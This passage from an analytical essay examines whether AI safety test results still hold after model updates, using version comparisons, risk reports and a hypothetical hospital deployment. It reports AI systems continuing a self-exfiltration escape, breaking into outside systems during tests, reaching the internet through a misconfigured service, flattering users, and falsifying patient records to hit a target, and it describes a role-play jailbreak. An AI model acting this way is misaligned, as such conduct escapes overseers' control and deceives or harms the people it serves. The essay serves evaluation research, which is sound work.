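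A related problem changed much less. When Opus 4 was told in a test scenario that it had already copied itself out of Anthropic's servers, it would generally continue the escape. Anthropic's ordinary training did little to discourage this, and the company added specific training against it only very late, so the behaviour was still largely present in the final model. By Anthropic's account, further training mostly removed one fault but left a related one in place. No single measure of how much the early and final versions differed could have predicted both outcomes.

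#### Two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview

Capability can also change between checkpoints. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), assesses how well the model Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 can carry out cyberattacks. One test, "The Last Ones", is a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that AISI estimates would take human experts about 20 hours. The Decoder reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model.

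AISI later received a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this checkpoint completed the same attack in 6 of 10 attempts. With only ten attempts per checkpoint, this is weak evidence that the newer one was better. If the two were equally good, a gap at least this large would appear in about 37 per cent of such comparisons (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.37).

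The newer checkpoint also completed "Cooling Tower", a simulated network that no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI concluded that its estimate of frontier AI capabilities can change meaningfully between iterations of the same model.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined results from about fifteen cyber benchmarks and describes the April version of Mythos Preview as much stronger than the early one. It estimates that the April version was about seven months ahead of the trend in cyber capability (90 per cent confidence interval: 3 to 13 months), that GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead, and that the early version was very close to GPT-5.5. These estimates are uncertain, but they suggest that two versions with the same name were about four or five months of typical progress apart.

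The difference between the early and April versions of Mythos Preview confused the public debate about the model. Some sceptics said it was hardly better than GPT-5.5 at cyber tasks, and Epoch AI notes that they weren't necessarily wrong, because some of the published benchmarks had used the early version. Anthropic gave the April version to the companies in Project Glasswing, its programme for securing important software, so anyone who judged those companies' model by the early scores would have underestimated it.

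The released version can also be weaker than the tested one. OpenAI had o3 benchmarked in December 2024, months before its release. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* quotes ARC Prize, which ran the benchmark, as saying that every released version used less computing power than the one it had tested. An OpenAI employee said the company had since optimised the model for speed, cost and real-world use.

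GPT-6 Astra may be a similar case. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI obtained the model's published scores under the best possible conditions and says the scores may differ slightly from those of the model in ChatGPT. In a test of dangerous capabilities, this kind of mismatch errs toward overstating the risk, but honesty and refusals may get better or worse when the model has less time to reason.

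### Which developers say they tested the released version

In late 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that compares AI companies' safety practices, reviewed one model from each of eight developers. It listed four developers as having run their final safety evaluations on the version they released. It also recorded what outside testers had received.

| Developer and model | Final tests on the released version | Access for outside testers |
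|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Yes | An early checkpoint for AISI and a pre-release one for Apollo |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Yes | Early checkpoints and final launch candidates |
| xAI, Grok-4 | Yes | Up to a helpful-only or base model |
| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | Yes | Up to a helpful-only or base model |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Not listed | A preview version labelled 05-06, with safety filters off |
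| Meta, Llama 4 | Not listed | Not mentioned |
| DeepSeek, R1 | Not listed | Not mentioned |
| Alibaba, Qwen3-Max | Not listed | Not mentioned |

"Not listed" means only that the comparison contains no record of the developer testing the released version, though the developer may have done so. A "yes" also gives limited assurance, because some entries rest on the companies' own answers to a survey, and a final round of testing may repeat only part of the earlier work.

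Outside testers had less opportunity to examine the final product. AISI received its checkpoint of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 22 September 2025, a week before the date in the released version's identifier. The outside organisations then sent Anthropic summaries of their first findings. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic could try to reproduce these findings on both the early and the final versions. This is a reasonable compromise when time is short, but the outside testers depend on Anthropic to check whether their findings hold for the final version.

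OpenAI's publication terms give outsiders a reason to test again after release. Outsiders need OpenAI's approval to publish results from before the release, but they don't need it to publish results from tests they later run independently on the deployed model.

### Pinning versions and testing each change

A developer that takes the stricter view can still start testing before the model is final. It can give outside experts a late checkpoint for the tests that take weeks, fix the problems they find, and then rerun some of the tests on the final weights. The rerun should include every test that led to a fix, because those results are the most likely to have changed. The developer needs both rounds because a hurried test of the final model might miss something that a careful test of an earlier one would find.

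Customers can avoid unplanned changes by pinning the version they use. The hospital would request Larch by its exact identifier, larch-2-0310, instead of the alias larch-2. It would also need to freeze its own part of the system. The configuration in Reynolds's law-firm example includes the model build, the index of the legal database, the retrieval settings, the system prompt, the drafting template, the citation checker and the instructions for the reviewing lawyer. A change to any of these could affect the firm's memos.

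A customer who pins an old version also keeps its faults. That version may not receive the developer's latest training against a newly discovered attack, and the developer may eventually withdraw it. The hospital therefore needs a way to move to a new version, which requires knowing what has changed. Reynolds says that customers need notice of changes to the model, its safety layer, its retrieval system and the interface they use to reach it. He also wants developers to say which product changes would invalidate their test results. The hospital could work out what to test from a change log entry such as "New weights and the same filter; earlier refusal results no longer apply", whereas "Improved responses" would be of little use.

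The hospital can then run a regression test, a fixed set of requests that it repeats after every change to find out what has become worse. For this it needs the result for each request as well as the total score. Suppose the August version of Larch again refuses 490 of the 500 harmful requests. If the old version's ten failures were about petty fraud and the new version's are about poisons, the service has become more dangerous with no change in its score. Reynolds therefore asks developers to keep the results for each item, along with the prompts, the grader's decisions and the exact build, so that someone can later compare the versions' failures.

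Reynolds suggests rotating the questions that testers hold back, because developers may train on a fixed set or adjust the model until it passes. He also recommends a shadow phase, in which the new system runs beside ordinary work without affecting it. At the hospital, both versions would answer each patient's question, but patients would see only the old version's answers while staff compared the two. The hospital could then find problems in how the new version answers its own patients' questions, without exposing patients to untested answers.

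Anthropic's work on Claude Opus 4.1 shows that a developer can do a good deal of safety testing even for a small update. Anthropic tested refusals and reward hacking, and also reported results on child safety, political and discriminatory bias, malicious use of computer control and coding agents, and prompt injection, in which hidden instructions in a web page or file take over the model.

### Urgent fixes and the cost of testing every build

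The main objection to the stricter view is that full re-testing after every change would make models less safe. Suppose someone discovers that Larch will explain how to make a poison if the request is written as a poem. The developer could add a filter that afternoon, but if it had to repeat a month of tests first, anyone who knew the trick could keep using it for that month. Developers might also put off many small improvements, because each one would require another round of testing.

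Reynolds argues that an update requires re-examining only the inferences whose object, conditions or assumptions it changes, so he doesn't ask for full re-testing. Task definitions, rules for choosing test cases, reference answers and scoring procedures can often stay the same, and so can evidence about parts of the system that the update didn't affect. Claims about what the model produces need new evidence when the build changes materially. How much new testing is enough depends on the stakes, how much outsiders can find out about the change, and how broad a claim the developer or customer wants to make.

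For the poem filter, the developer doesn't need to repeat its tests of what the weights could do with no filter, because the weights haven't changed. It needs to check that the filter stops the poem and small variations of it, and that Larch still answers a parent who asks what to do after a child has swallowed bleach. It could run these checks quickly before the filter goes live and more fully in the following days. If the filter blocks too many innocent questions, the developer can remove it.

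The reply is weaker if the developer fixes the problem by retraining the model. Retraining changes the weights that produce every answer, including answers unrelated to poisons or poems, so the developer can't easily tell which behaviour is unchanged. The developer can still reuse its questions and scoring rules, but must rerun a broad set of the questions. This is a reason to use a filter as the emergency fix and save retraining for a planned release, though a filter may be easier for attackers to get around.

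The word "materially" also leaves part of the disagreement unresolved. Without exceptions for trivial changes, the stricter view would require a new test after every adjustment to the software that serves the model, which is impractical. But if only material changes require new evidence about the model's answers, someone has to decide which changes are material. The thresholds and margins in the first view are meant to answer the same question.

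The two views still differ over the burden of proof. On the first view, Larch's developer may rely on the March result for the August version unless there is a sign that the change was large. On the stricter view, it first needs evidence that the change made no important difference. The stricter view seems better for refusals and honesty, but it is less compelling for a dangerous ability that the model is far from having.

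Customers have a harder time than developers because they often can't find out what has changed. If a provider will neither let a customer freeze a build nor explain its updates, Reynolds recommends that the customer authorise a narrower use or attach conditions to it. The hospital might let Larch explain appointment letters but not answer questions about medicines.

Fast turnover makes this worse. If the hospital needs eight weeks to test a version and the provider replaces the model every six, each result will describe a version that has already been replaced. The hospital could look for a provider that lets it pin a version, or find a shorter test that is good enough for a narrower use. Reynolds concludes that if it can do neither, the planned use may be impractical, and that evidence about an earlier model does not apply by default just because versions change quickly.

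## The view that safety claims must be dated and renewed

On the first two views, nobody has to reconsider a result until the model changes. On a third view, a safety claim should expire on a set date. The hospital would record that Larch is safe enough to answer patients' questions until 31 December. On 1 January it would have to renew the claim or stop relying on it, even if nobody had reported a problem or released a new version.

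The argument for an expiry date is that the claim can become false even if the model hasn't changed. Patients start asking about subjects the test didn't cover, attackers learn new tricks, and a supplier can switch off a filter by mistake. The hospital won't hear about most of these changes. An expiry date requires whoever wants to keep relying on the claim to find evidence that it still holds, whereas otherwise the claim would stay in force until someone objected. Annual car inspections work this way, since the certificate lapses whether or not anyone has noticed that the brakes are worn.

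A lapsed claim may well still be true, but nobody is entitled to rely on it until someone has checked it. The check can also use evidence that no pre-release test could supply. By December, for example, the hospital has months of conversations with its own patients, including those who write in Polish.

### How long a claim should last

A simple model shows what an expiry date can achieve. Suppose that events which make the claim false occur at random, at an average rate of λ a month, and that each renewal finds and repairs whatever has gone wrong. If the hospital renews the claim every T months, the average share of the time during which it relies on a false claim is:

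F = 1 − (1 − e^(−λT)) / (λT)

If such events happen once a year on average, F is about 21 per cent when the claim is renewed every six months, 12 per cent when it is renewed every three months and 4 per cent when it is renewed monthly. Real renewals miss some of these events, so the true shares would be higher.

F depends only on the product of λ and T, so monitoring that immediately catches half of these events and leads to immediate repairs helps exactly as much as renewing twice as often. Thorough renewals are expensive, so people who want expiry dates usually want continuous evidence from use as well.

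### Anthropic's Risk Reports

Anthropic moved towards this view in February 2026, when version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy replaced the rule of 4x effective compute or six months. Under version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report describes the company's models and safeguards as of a coverage date no more than 30 days before publication. It covers every model the public can use on that date, and internal models that could pose significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than the models in earlier reports.

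In a Risk Report, Anthropic must set out the test results, the safeguards, the remaining risk and its reasons for thinking that the benefits justify that risk. It must also describe noteworthy cases in which its safeguards differed from what the previous report described, and say whether its decisions to use new models internally still appear reasonable.

Anthropic doesn't publish a Risk Report with each release. Between reports, it publishes a separate analysis if it releases a model that it judges significantly more capable than every model whose relevant risks it has already analysed publicly. If it judges that an internal model poses significantly greater risks, it has 30 days after making that judgement to publish the analysis. It can analyse similar models together if it justifies the grouping.

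A Risk Report covers much more than the compute trigger did, including whether the safeguards work. The old preliminary check could never have detected a broken filter, because a broken filter doesn't increase effective compute. The report's coverage date also shows which period its claims describe.

Anthropic gave up a number that outsiders could hold it to. The test is now whether a model is "significantly more capable", and Anthropic decides when a model qualifies. The baseline for comparison used to be the last model to go through a comprehensive assessment, but it now includes any model whose relevant risks Anthropic has analysed in public, even in a system card. If every release gets such an analysis, each one raises the baseline for the next, and a series of modest gains may never produce a model that counts as significantly more capable. The schedule for Risk Reports limits this problem,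 because the next report has to cover whatever Anthropic has released by then.

The consequences of a bad result are also less definite. Version 2.2 required stronger safeguards for a model that Anthropic couldn't show to be far enough below a threshold. Under version 3.4, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and what happens to the model. Anthropic commits to delaying development only in certain competitive situations, such as when it has a significant lead, although it says it would strongly consider a pause in others. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Zvi lists criticisms by the policy advocate Nathan Calvin, including that version 3 abandons unilateral commitments to slow or stop when the company can't give enough assurance about risk.

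Version 3.4 dates Anthropic's claims and sets a schedule for renewing them, but it has no rule that makes them expire. Anthropic would break its policy by publishing a report late, but its models would stay on sale.

### Keeping a safety case current

To decide what needs renewing, a developer has to know which evidence supports which claim. A safety case sets this out in a structured argument that a system is safe enough in a given setting. Regulators in aviation and nuclear power have long relied on safety cases. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that making them as rigorous for AI as for aircraft will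 be hard.

The misalignment chapter of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) has a similar structure, dividing its argument into eight numbered claims. One supporting claim is that experience with earlier Anthropic models makes severe hidden misalignment unlikely in the models the report covers. This is carry-forward, stated openly enough for critics to challenge. The main reason to doubt the claim is that capabilities and behaviour might change suddenly with scale, which the chapter lists among its limitations. The chapter covers models other than Claude Mythos 5 and the unreleased Model 2 in a short section near the end. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a commentary on the report, notes that Anthropic formalised its other two arguments, about automated research and about chemical and biological weapons, less fully.

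In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli, Krueger and Larsen (2024) describe a safety case as a developer's argument that its system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe in a particular setting over a limited period. The decision to deploy covers only that period. The limit makes the argument easier to defend, because the developer doesn't have to predict what attackers will be able to do in three years.

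A fixed period is still a guess about when the evidence will go out of date. *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (Cârlan et al., 2024) proposes linking the argument to measurements so that people can see which claims need attention when the system or its use changes. It adapts two methods from self-driving cars: writing the argument in a form that software can check for consistency, and attaching safety performance indicators to claims, which are measurements with limits that show whether a claim still holds. The paper demonstrates the approach on a template for a safety case about offensive cyber capabilities. Revision is only partly automatic because people still have to judge the evidence.

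#### One claim at the hospital

Suppose the hospital's safety case includes the claim that Larch gives dangerous advice about medicines in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations. Pharmacists check a random sample of 500 conversations each week. The indicator for this claim is the number of dangerous answers they found over the latest six weeks. If they found none in those 3,000 conversations, the 95 per cent upper bound on the true rate is just under 1 in 1,000, barely low enough to support the claim.

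In the seventh week the pharmacists find one dangerous answer. The upper bound rises to about 0.16 per cent, so the hospital marks the claim as unresolved, along with every claim that depends on it, including the main claim that the service is safe enough for patients. The claim that patients' records stay private keeps its status because it rests on other evidence.

As agreed in advance, the hospital restricts Larch to explaining appointment letters while staff look for the cause. They may find that the developer has moved the alias to a new snapshot, in which case the hospital returns to the old one or tests the new one. If patients have begun asking about a drug that the original test didn't cover, staff need new test questions. They may also find that nothing has changed. Even if the true rate were 1 in 10,000, the pharmacists would find at least one dangerous answer in about a quarter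 of six-week periods. A larger sample, with a limit that allows for an occasional bad answer, would cause fewer false alarms but take more of the pharmacists' time.

### OpenAI's staged reviews

*Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published on 18 November 2026, ties renewal to a model's progress from research to public release. It describes three stages, with a safety review before a model can advance to the next. During research, OpenAI keeps the model in isolated environments. When employees start using it, OpenAI tests its alignment and monitors its behaviour closely. After public release, OpenAI also has to protect against misuse and misalignment on a much larger scale.

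The argument for a model's safety has to change between stages because the model's setting changes. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* that a model in internal use can reach more of the internet, OpenAI's Slack messages, code and internal infrastructure. A claim that the model can't do much damage because it is isolated then no longer applies, even if the weights are identical. At that stage, OpenAI relies more on alignment, system-level protections and live monitoring.

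IT之家 reports that OpenAI also stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days after a safeguard failed. On 20 September, a model in training had used a misconfigured network service to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI has since built a "Control Room" that can stop a research workload from producing further output within 35 seconds of an order.

A review between stages can't renew a safety claim about a model that has already reached the last stage. After release, OpenAI depends on monitoring and on its own decision to review the claim again.

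The thresholds behind the reviews are also out of date by OpenAI's own account. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards before deployment for a model that reaches "High" capability, and also during development for one that reaches "Critical". OpenAI (2026) still described the framework in May as the foundation of its approach. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that by August OpenAI was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds that largely date from 2023. In mid-November, the 2025 version still appeared to be the latest one published.

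### Problems that monitoring finds too late

Evidence from use often arrives after the harm. Suppose an update makes Larch's advice dangerous in 1 conversation in 200. The hospital's pharmacists have a 92 per cent chance of finding at least one example within a week, but if the hospital handles 20,000 conversations a week, about 100 will have contained dangerous advice by then. That is a serious failure when the advice is about medicines. A single case of help with a biological weapon could be a catastrophe, so a developer can't wait for an indicator to change.

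Renewal can also miss a fault for a long time. Anthropic runs classifiers meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic Risk Report* that from May 2025 to April 2026 these classifiers did not run on traffic from the platforms where contractors rate and converse with the models. Roughly 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges. A flag intended for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging. Anthropic published its February Risk Report while the classifiers were still off for this traffic.

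Anthropic disclosed the failure in its August report. It had searched the contractors' messages with Claude Sonnet 5, which flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. This is fairly reassuring about what people did, but it doesn't show that the arrangement was safe. Anthropic acknowledged that before April a malicious person could probably have got a job with one of its vendors.

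People who favour dated claims can point out that the duty to report changes in safeguards gave Anthropic a reason to publish all this. The case also shows that an indicator should confirm the monitor is running, because a lack of alarms can mean either that nothing is wrong or that the monitor is off. The hospital should therefore record how many conversations its monitor checked, and regularly send a known dangerous request through each route to confirm that the filter stops it.

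A second failure went undetected for about three months. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Casar, members of the US Congress cite Anthropic's account of incidents in which its models broke into outside systems during cybersecurity tests, the earliest in April 2026. Anthropic began reviewing its test transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure and eight days after the coverage date of the August Risk Report. Even a complete and honest description of what Anthropic knew on the coverage date would have left out the April incident.

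Growth in capability may be just as hard to notice in time. Infobae's *Anthropic advirtió a los inversores que su IA es un riesgo* (2026) describes a share filing in which Anthropic warns investors that it measures its pace of development with lagging indicators and might not recognise a significant acceleration until afterwards. A policy that calls for an extra analysis once Anthropic judges a model significantly more capable depends on Anthropic making that judgement early enough.

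Faster monitoring would help with some of these problems. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*, OpenAI designed its new system to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. The sessions in which Anthropic's models entered outside systems involved 10 to 34 hours of active work, so an alert that quick could have let someone intervene before most of the work was done, if the monitor covered those sessions and recognised the behaviour. Fast alerts would help less against a person who needs only one answer. For severe harms that happen quickly, developers still need tests and safeguards before release, which an expiry date can supplement but not replace.

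### Versions released between reports

Anthropic published its August report on 14 August with a coverage date of 15 July, 30 days earlier. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* notes that the coverage date fell before the release of Claude Opus 5, and under the six-month limit the next report isn't due until February 2027. If Anthropic takes the full six months, the newest full account will be seven months old by the time the next report appears. Zvi objects in *Anthropic Risk Report* that even the month between coverage and publication is now a long gap.

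Outside review takes longer still. METR published its assessment of the August report, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), on 20 October, 97 days after the coverage date. METR describes the review as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto or redact the review, but it made no redactions and METR changed none of its conclusions. Zvi summarises the review as questioning the report's methodology but affirming that the risk is low.

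Later evidence can also strengthen a safety claim. In the earlier report, Anthropic concluded in February that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (METR, 2026), published on 8 May, found that the report didn't adequately support this conclusion, but agreed with it because of evidence that had emerged since the model's release. That evidence came too late to help anyone deciding in February whether to release the model.

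Anthropic can reply that it never meant Risk Reports to be the only check. It publishes a system card with a major release and compares the new model with earlier ones, as it did for Opus 5. According to the changelog for version 3.4, Anthropic wants Risk Reports to be more thorough than system cards and to stay applicable for several months. It is less plausible that they stay applicable that long for refusals or honesty than for capabilities, because grouping similar models in those cases assumes part of what the tests need to show.

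Shorter intervals would reduce the gap, but they could bring back the rushed testing that came with Anthropic's old three-month rule. Anthropic (2026) admits it once missed that deadline by three days. A developer that has to renew everything every month may copy last month's conclusions under a new date.

A developer can avoid some of this by giving each claim its own expiry date. For Larch, the claim that the weights lack a dangerous laboratory skill could last six months, as long as the margin is wide and nobody has found a better way to bring the skill out. The claim that the service refuses harmful requests could expire after six weeks or at the next change to the weights or filter, whichever came first. An ordinary update would then cut short only the claims it might have affected, and re-testing at each expiry date would catch changes that nobody had announced.

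## How much behaviour changes when a model is updated

Each of the three views depends on an assumption about how much a model's behaviour changes when its developer updates it. If Larch's refusal rate rarely changed by more than a point, its developer could rely on the March result for several versions. If it often changed by 20 points, even a six-week expiry date could leave the hospital relying on an outdated result. Researchers have measured such changes by giving the same test to successive versions of a model, some weeks apart and others a generation apart.

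### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models then behind ChatGPT. In its best-known result, GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84.0 to 51.1 per cent. Half of the 1,000 numbers were prime, so the June version did about as well as random guessing. GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 49.6 to 76.2 per cent.

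Many readers concluded that GPT-4 had become less able. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, objected that the test showed a change in GPT-4's behaviour but did not show that it had become less able. The first version of the paper had tested only prime numbers, so a model that called every number prime would have scored 100%. When Narayanan and Kapoor tested composite numbers, they found that the models were mostly guessing and that the update had changed which guess GPT-4 usually gave.

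The later version of the paper, which includes composite numbers, supports part of this objection, because the June model classified nearly every number as composite. But the March model did more than guess, at least when the prompt asked it to reason step by step. It scored 84.0 per cent with that instruction and 59.6 per cent without it. The June model scored 51 per cent either way because it did not follow the instruction. Its answers averaged four characters, compared with 638 for the March model. A different prompt might have made it reason again, so the experiment doesn't show whether it had lost the ability.

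On 50 programming problems, the share of GPT-4's answers that ran and passed without editing fell from 52 per cent for the March version to 10 per cent for the June version, which had started to put formatting marks around its code. Once Chen and colleagues removed the extra text, the June version's pass rate was 70 per cent, against 52 for the March version. GPT-4 had become better at these problems even though its original score fell, but a company whose software ran the code automatically would still have had a broken product.

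The safety results also differed between the two models. Chen and colleagues asked 100 questions that a model shouldn't answer directly, and labelled the replies by hand. GPT-4 answered 21 of them in March and 5 in June. GPT-3.5 answered 2 and then 8, a rise small enough to be chance. They then added a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's refusals, which told the model to play an amoral chatbot. With the jailbreak, GPT-4 answered 78 per cent of the questions in March and 31 per cent in June, while GPT-3.5 answered 100 per cent and then 96 per cent. The test covered only one jailbreak and a short list of questions, and Chen and colleagues could only guess that OpenAI had added a stronger safety layer to GPT-4. Still, GPT-4's improvement would have been a poor guide to how GPT-3.5 changed, even though the same company updated both over the same three months.

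A model's overall score can stay fairly steady while many of its individual answers change. GPT-4's accuracy on a US medical licensing exam fell from 86.6 to 82.4 per cent, but 12.2 per cent of its answers changed. This means that up to about 8 per cent of its answers could have gone from right to wrong, and up to about 4 per cent from wrong to right.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it within days and published two posts explaining what had gone wrong.

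OpenAI reported that the update did well in automated evaluations, went through the usual safety tests, and seemed popular with the small group of users who tried it. Some of the expert testers who talked to the model felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the quantitative results. None of the tests it used to decide on a release measured sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear.

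OpenAI thought that several changes had combined badly, although each had looked useful alone. One was a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI had expected the update to be fairly subtle, so it hadn't announced it in advance. It misjudged how much the model's behaviour would change, even though it had the weights, the training data and its own test results. OpenAI didn't publish sycophancy rates for the old and new versions, so outsiders can't compare the size of this shift with the others.

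GPT-4o was still sycophantic after OpenAI restored the earlier version. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) tested it in the ChatGPT interface in October 2025 and found about three times as much harmful behaviour per turn as in its successor, GPT-5. GPT-5 still averaged nearly one instance of flattery per turn.

### Changes under one name

Kirgis and colleagues had another AI model, Kimi K2, play a person with delusional or conspiratorial ideas in 20-turn conversations. Graders recorded harmful behaviours, such as flattering the person or reinforcing a delusion, and helpful ones, such as disagreeing or suggesting outside help. They weighted each instance by its strength.

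The team compared its early October results for GPT-5, accessed through OpenAI's programming interface (API), with results from mid-August. In August the model had shown roughly ten times as much harmful behaviour as helpful behaviour, but by October the ratio had roughly reversed. The model name was gpt-5-chat-latest both times, but this is an alias, which can point to different versions of a model over time.

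The August figures came from an earlier run by SpiralBench, whose method Kirgis and colleagues had borrowed. They kept only the results for the same 14 opening prompts. A difference between the two runs could explain part of the reversal, but GPT-4o scored about the same in both, so this is less likely to explain such a large change. The tenfold ratios are rough because each run had only 14 conversations, and a small difference can produce a large ratio when one of the numbers is close to zero.

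A likely cause is the update of 3 October 2025, which OpenAI made to improve ChatGPT's responses to people in distress. The dates fit, but the study doesn't establish the link. Outsiders couldn't tell whether OpenAI had changed the weights, the instructions or the serving software.

Behaviour also differed between the API and ChatGPT. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as in ChatGPT, and it suggested outside help about 40 times as often in ChatGPT. GPT-5 behaved somewhat worse in ChatGPT than through the API, though the gap was smaller. Someone who tested only the API would therefore have overestimated how much behaviour in ChatGPT improved with the move to GPT-5.

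#### Gemini 2.5 Pro and harmful persuasion

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro changed twice while Kowal, Timm and colleagues were developing a test of harmful persuasion (*It's the Thought that Counts*, 2025). The test tells a model to persuade someone of a stated belief and counts how often it tries. A second model plays the other person, and a third classifies each message as an attempt to persuade or not. The test includes 100 harmful topics in five categories, including physical violence and mass murder.

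Kowal and colleagues tested three versions of a Google model: the previews from 25 March and 6 May 2025, and the full release of 17 June. The May preview tried to persuade on these topics at a very high rate. They reported this to Google, and in the June release the rate was about 50 percentage points lower in two of the categories, one of them physical violence. They attribute part of the drop to their report, but can't separate its effect from that of any other changes Google made.

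Each category had only 20 topics, and an AI model did the grading. When Kowal and colleagues regraded another model's conversations with five graders, that model's attempt rate on harmful topics varied by up to 17 points, so the choice of grader is unlikely to explain a 50-point fall. According to the Future of Life Institute, the May preview was the version Google DeepMind gave to outside testers. A result on this behaviour from that preview would have been a poor description of the model Google released a few weeks later.

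Anthropic's own tests found mostly small changes between Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, but a test by Kowal and colleagues suggested a large change in one behaviour. Opus 4 attempted harmful persuasion on around 30 per cent of the topics, while Opus 4.1 appeared to be near zero in preliminary testing. The researchers had told Anthropic about their results too, so Anthropic may have trained against the problem.

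### From one generation to the next

A new generation usually brings new weights, new training data and often a new design, so one might expect larger changes. Grok and GPT became clearly worse on *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, which gives an AI agent a job, a set of rules and a performance target it can't honestly reach. In one scenario, the agent must invite 50 eligible patients a day to join a clinical trial, but only 30 qualify. Another 25 have a laboratory result just above the limit, and one model overwrote their records so they would pass. The table shows the results for all nine product families.

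| Family | Versions | Older model's violation rate | Newer model's violation rate | Change in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok | 4.1 to 4.20 | 40.0% | 62.8% | +22.8 (+11.3 to +34.8) |
| GPT | 5.1 to 5.5 | 6.3% | 21.2% | +14.9 (+4.9 to +26.2) |
| Qwen, small | 3-30B to 3.6-27B | 39.2% | 43.8% | +4.5 (−11.8 to +21.2) |
| Kimi K2 | 0905 to 2.6 | 32.5% | 33.8% | +1.2 (−11.2 to +15.0) |
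| Claude Opus | 4.5 to 4.7 | 1.3% | 0.0% | −1.3 (−3.9 to 0.0) |
| GLM | 4.6 to 5.1 | 30.4% | 25.0% | −5.4 (−20.0 to +9.3) |
| MiniMax | M2 to M2.7 | 42.5% | 35.9% | −6.6 (−15.0 to +1.8) |
| Qwen, large | 3-Max to 3.6-Max-Preview | 35.4% | 28.8% | −6.7 (−22.3 to +9.6) |
| Gemini Pro | 3.0 to 3.1 | 55.6% | 43.8% | −11.8 (−26.0 to +2.3) |

The seven families besides Grok and GPT may still have changed, because most of their intervals are wide. The small Qwen model, for example, could have become anywhere from 12 points better to 21 points worse. The average severity of violations fell in GLM, MiniMax and Gemini by more than chance would easily explain, so a family's violations can become less severe without becoming detectably less frequent.

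Four AI models graded the runs, and no person checked their verdicts. The benchmark also ran every agent with its randomness set to zero, so the results don't show how much a score would vary if someone ran the test again.

A small change in the task sometimes changed behaviour more than any of these updates did. In two of the scenarios, the agent's task is to check experimental data against statistical thresholds and write a report. The newer models broke the rules in 66.7 per cent of runs when the report was for a journal submission, but in only 4.5 per cent when it was for renewing a research grant.

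#### Eight models that accept images

In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026) had 26 specialists write 726 prompts meant to draw out harmful answers, half using only text and half combining text with an image. The researchers gave the same prompts to four models and later to their successors, and used human graders to assess the answers.

The share of attacks that succeeded rose from 19 to 27 per cent between GPT-4o and GPT-5, and from 9 to 19 per cent between Claude Sonnet 3.5 and 4.5. It fell from 62 to 55 per cent for Mistral's Pixtral models and from 39 to 34 per cent for Alibaba's Qwen models. After the updates, Claude still had the lowest rate and Pixtral the highest.

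The GPT total combines two opposite changes. The success rate of attacks with images rose from 9 per cent against GPT-4o to 27 per cent against GPT-5, while that of text-only attacks fell from 30 per cent to 26 per cent. A developer that reran only the text prompts would have reported an improvement.

These figures need some caution because Ford and colleagues used 17 graders in the first phase and 12 in the second, with no sign that the two panels were equally strict. A change in strictness would have moved the figures for all four families in the same direction (up if the second panel was stricter), so it could explain the rises or the falls, but not both. The paper also reports the first phase inconsistently. Its main text puts Claude Sonnet 3.5 below 3 per cent for both kinds of prompt, while the full results, used here, give 5 and 12 per cent.

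Part of the rise in GPT and Claude may come from a deliberate choice to reduce blanket refusals, which were far less common in the newer models. Developers often want fewer refusals because a model that refuses too readily turns away people with innocent questions, but a model that answers more often has more chances to give a bad answer.

#### Four generations of Gemma

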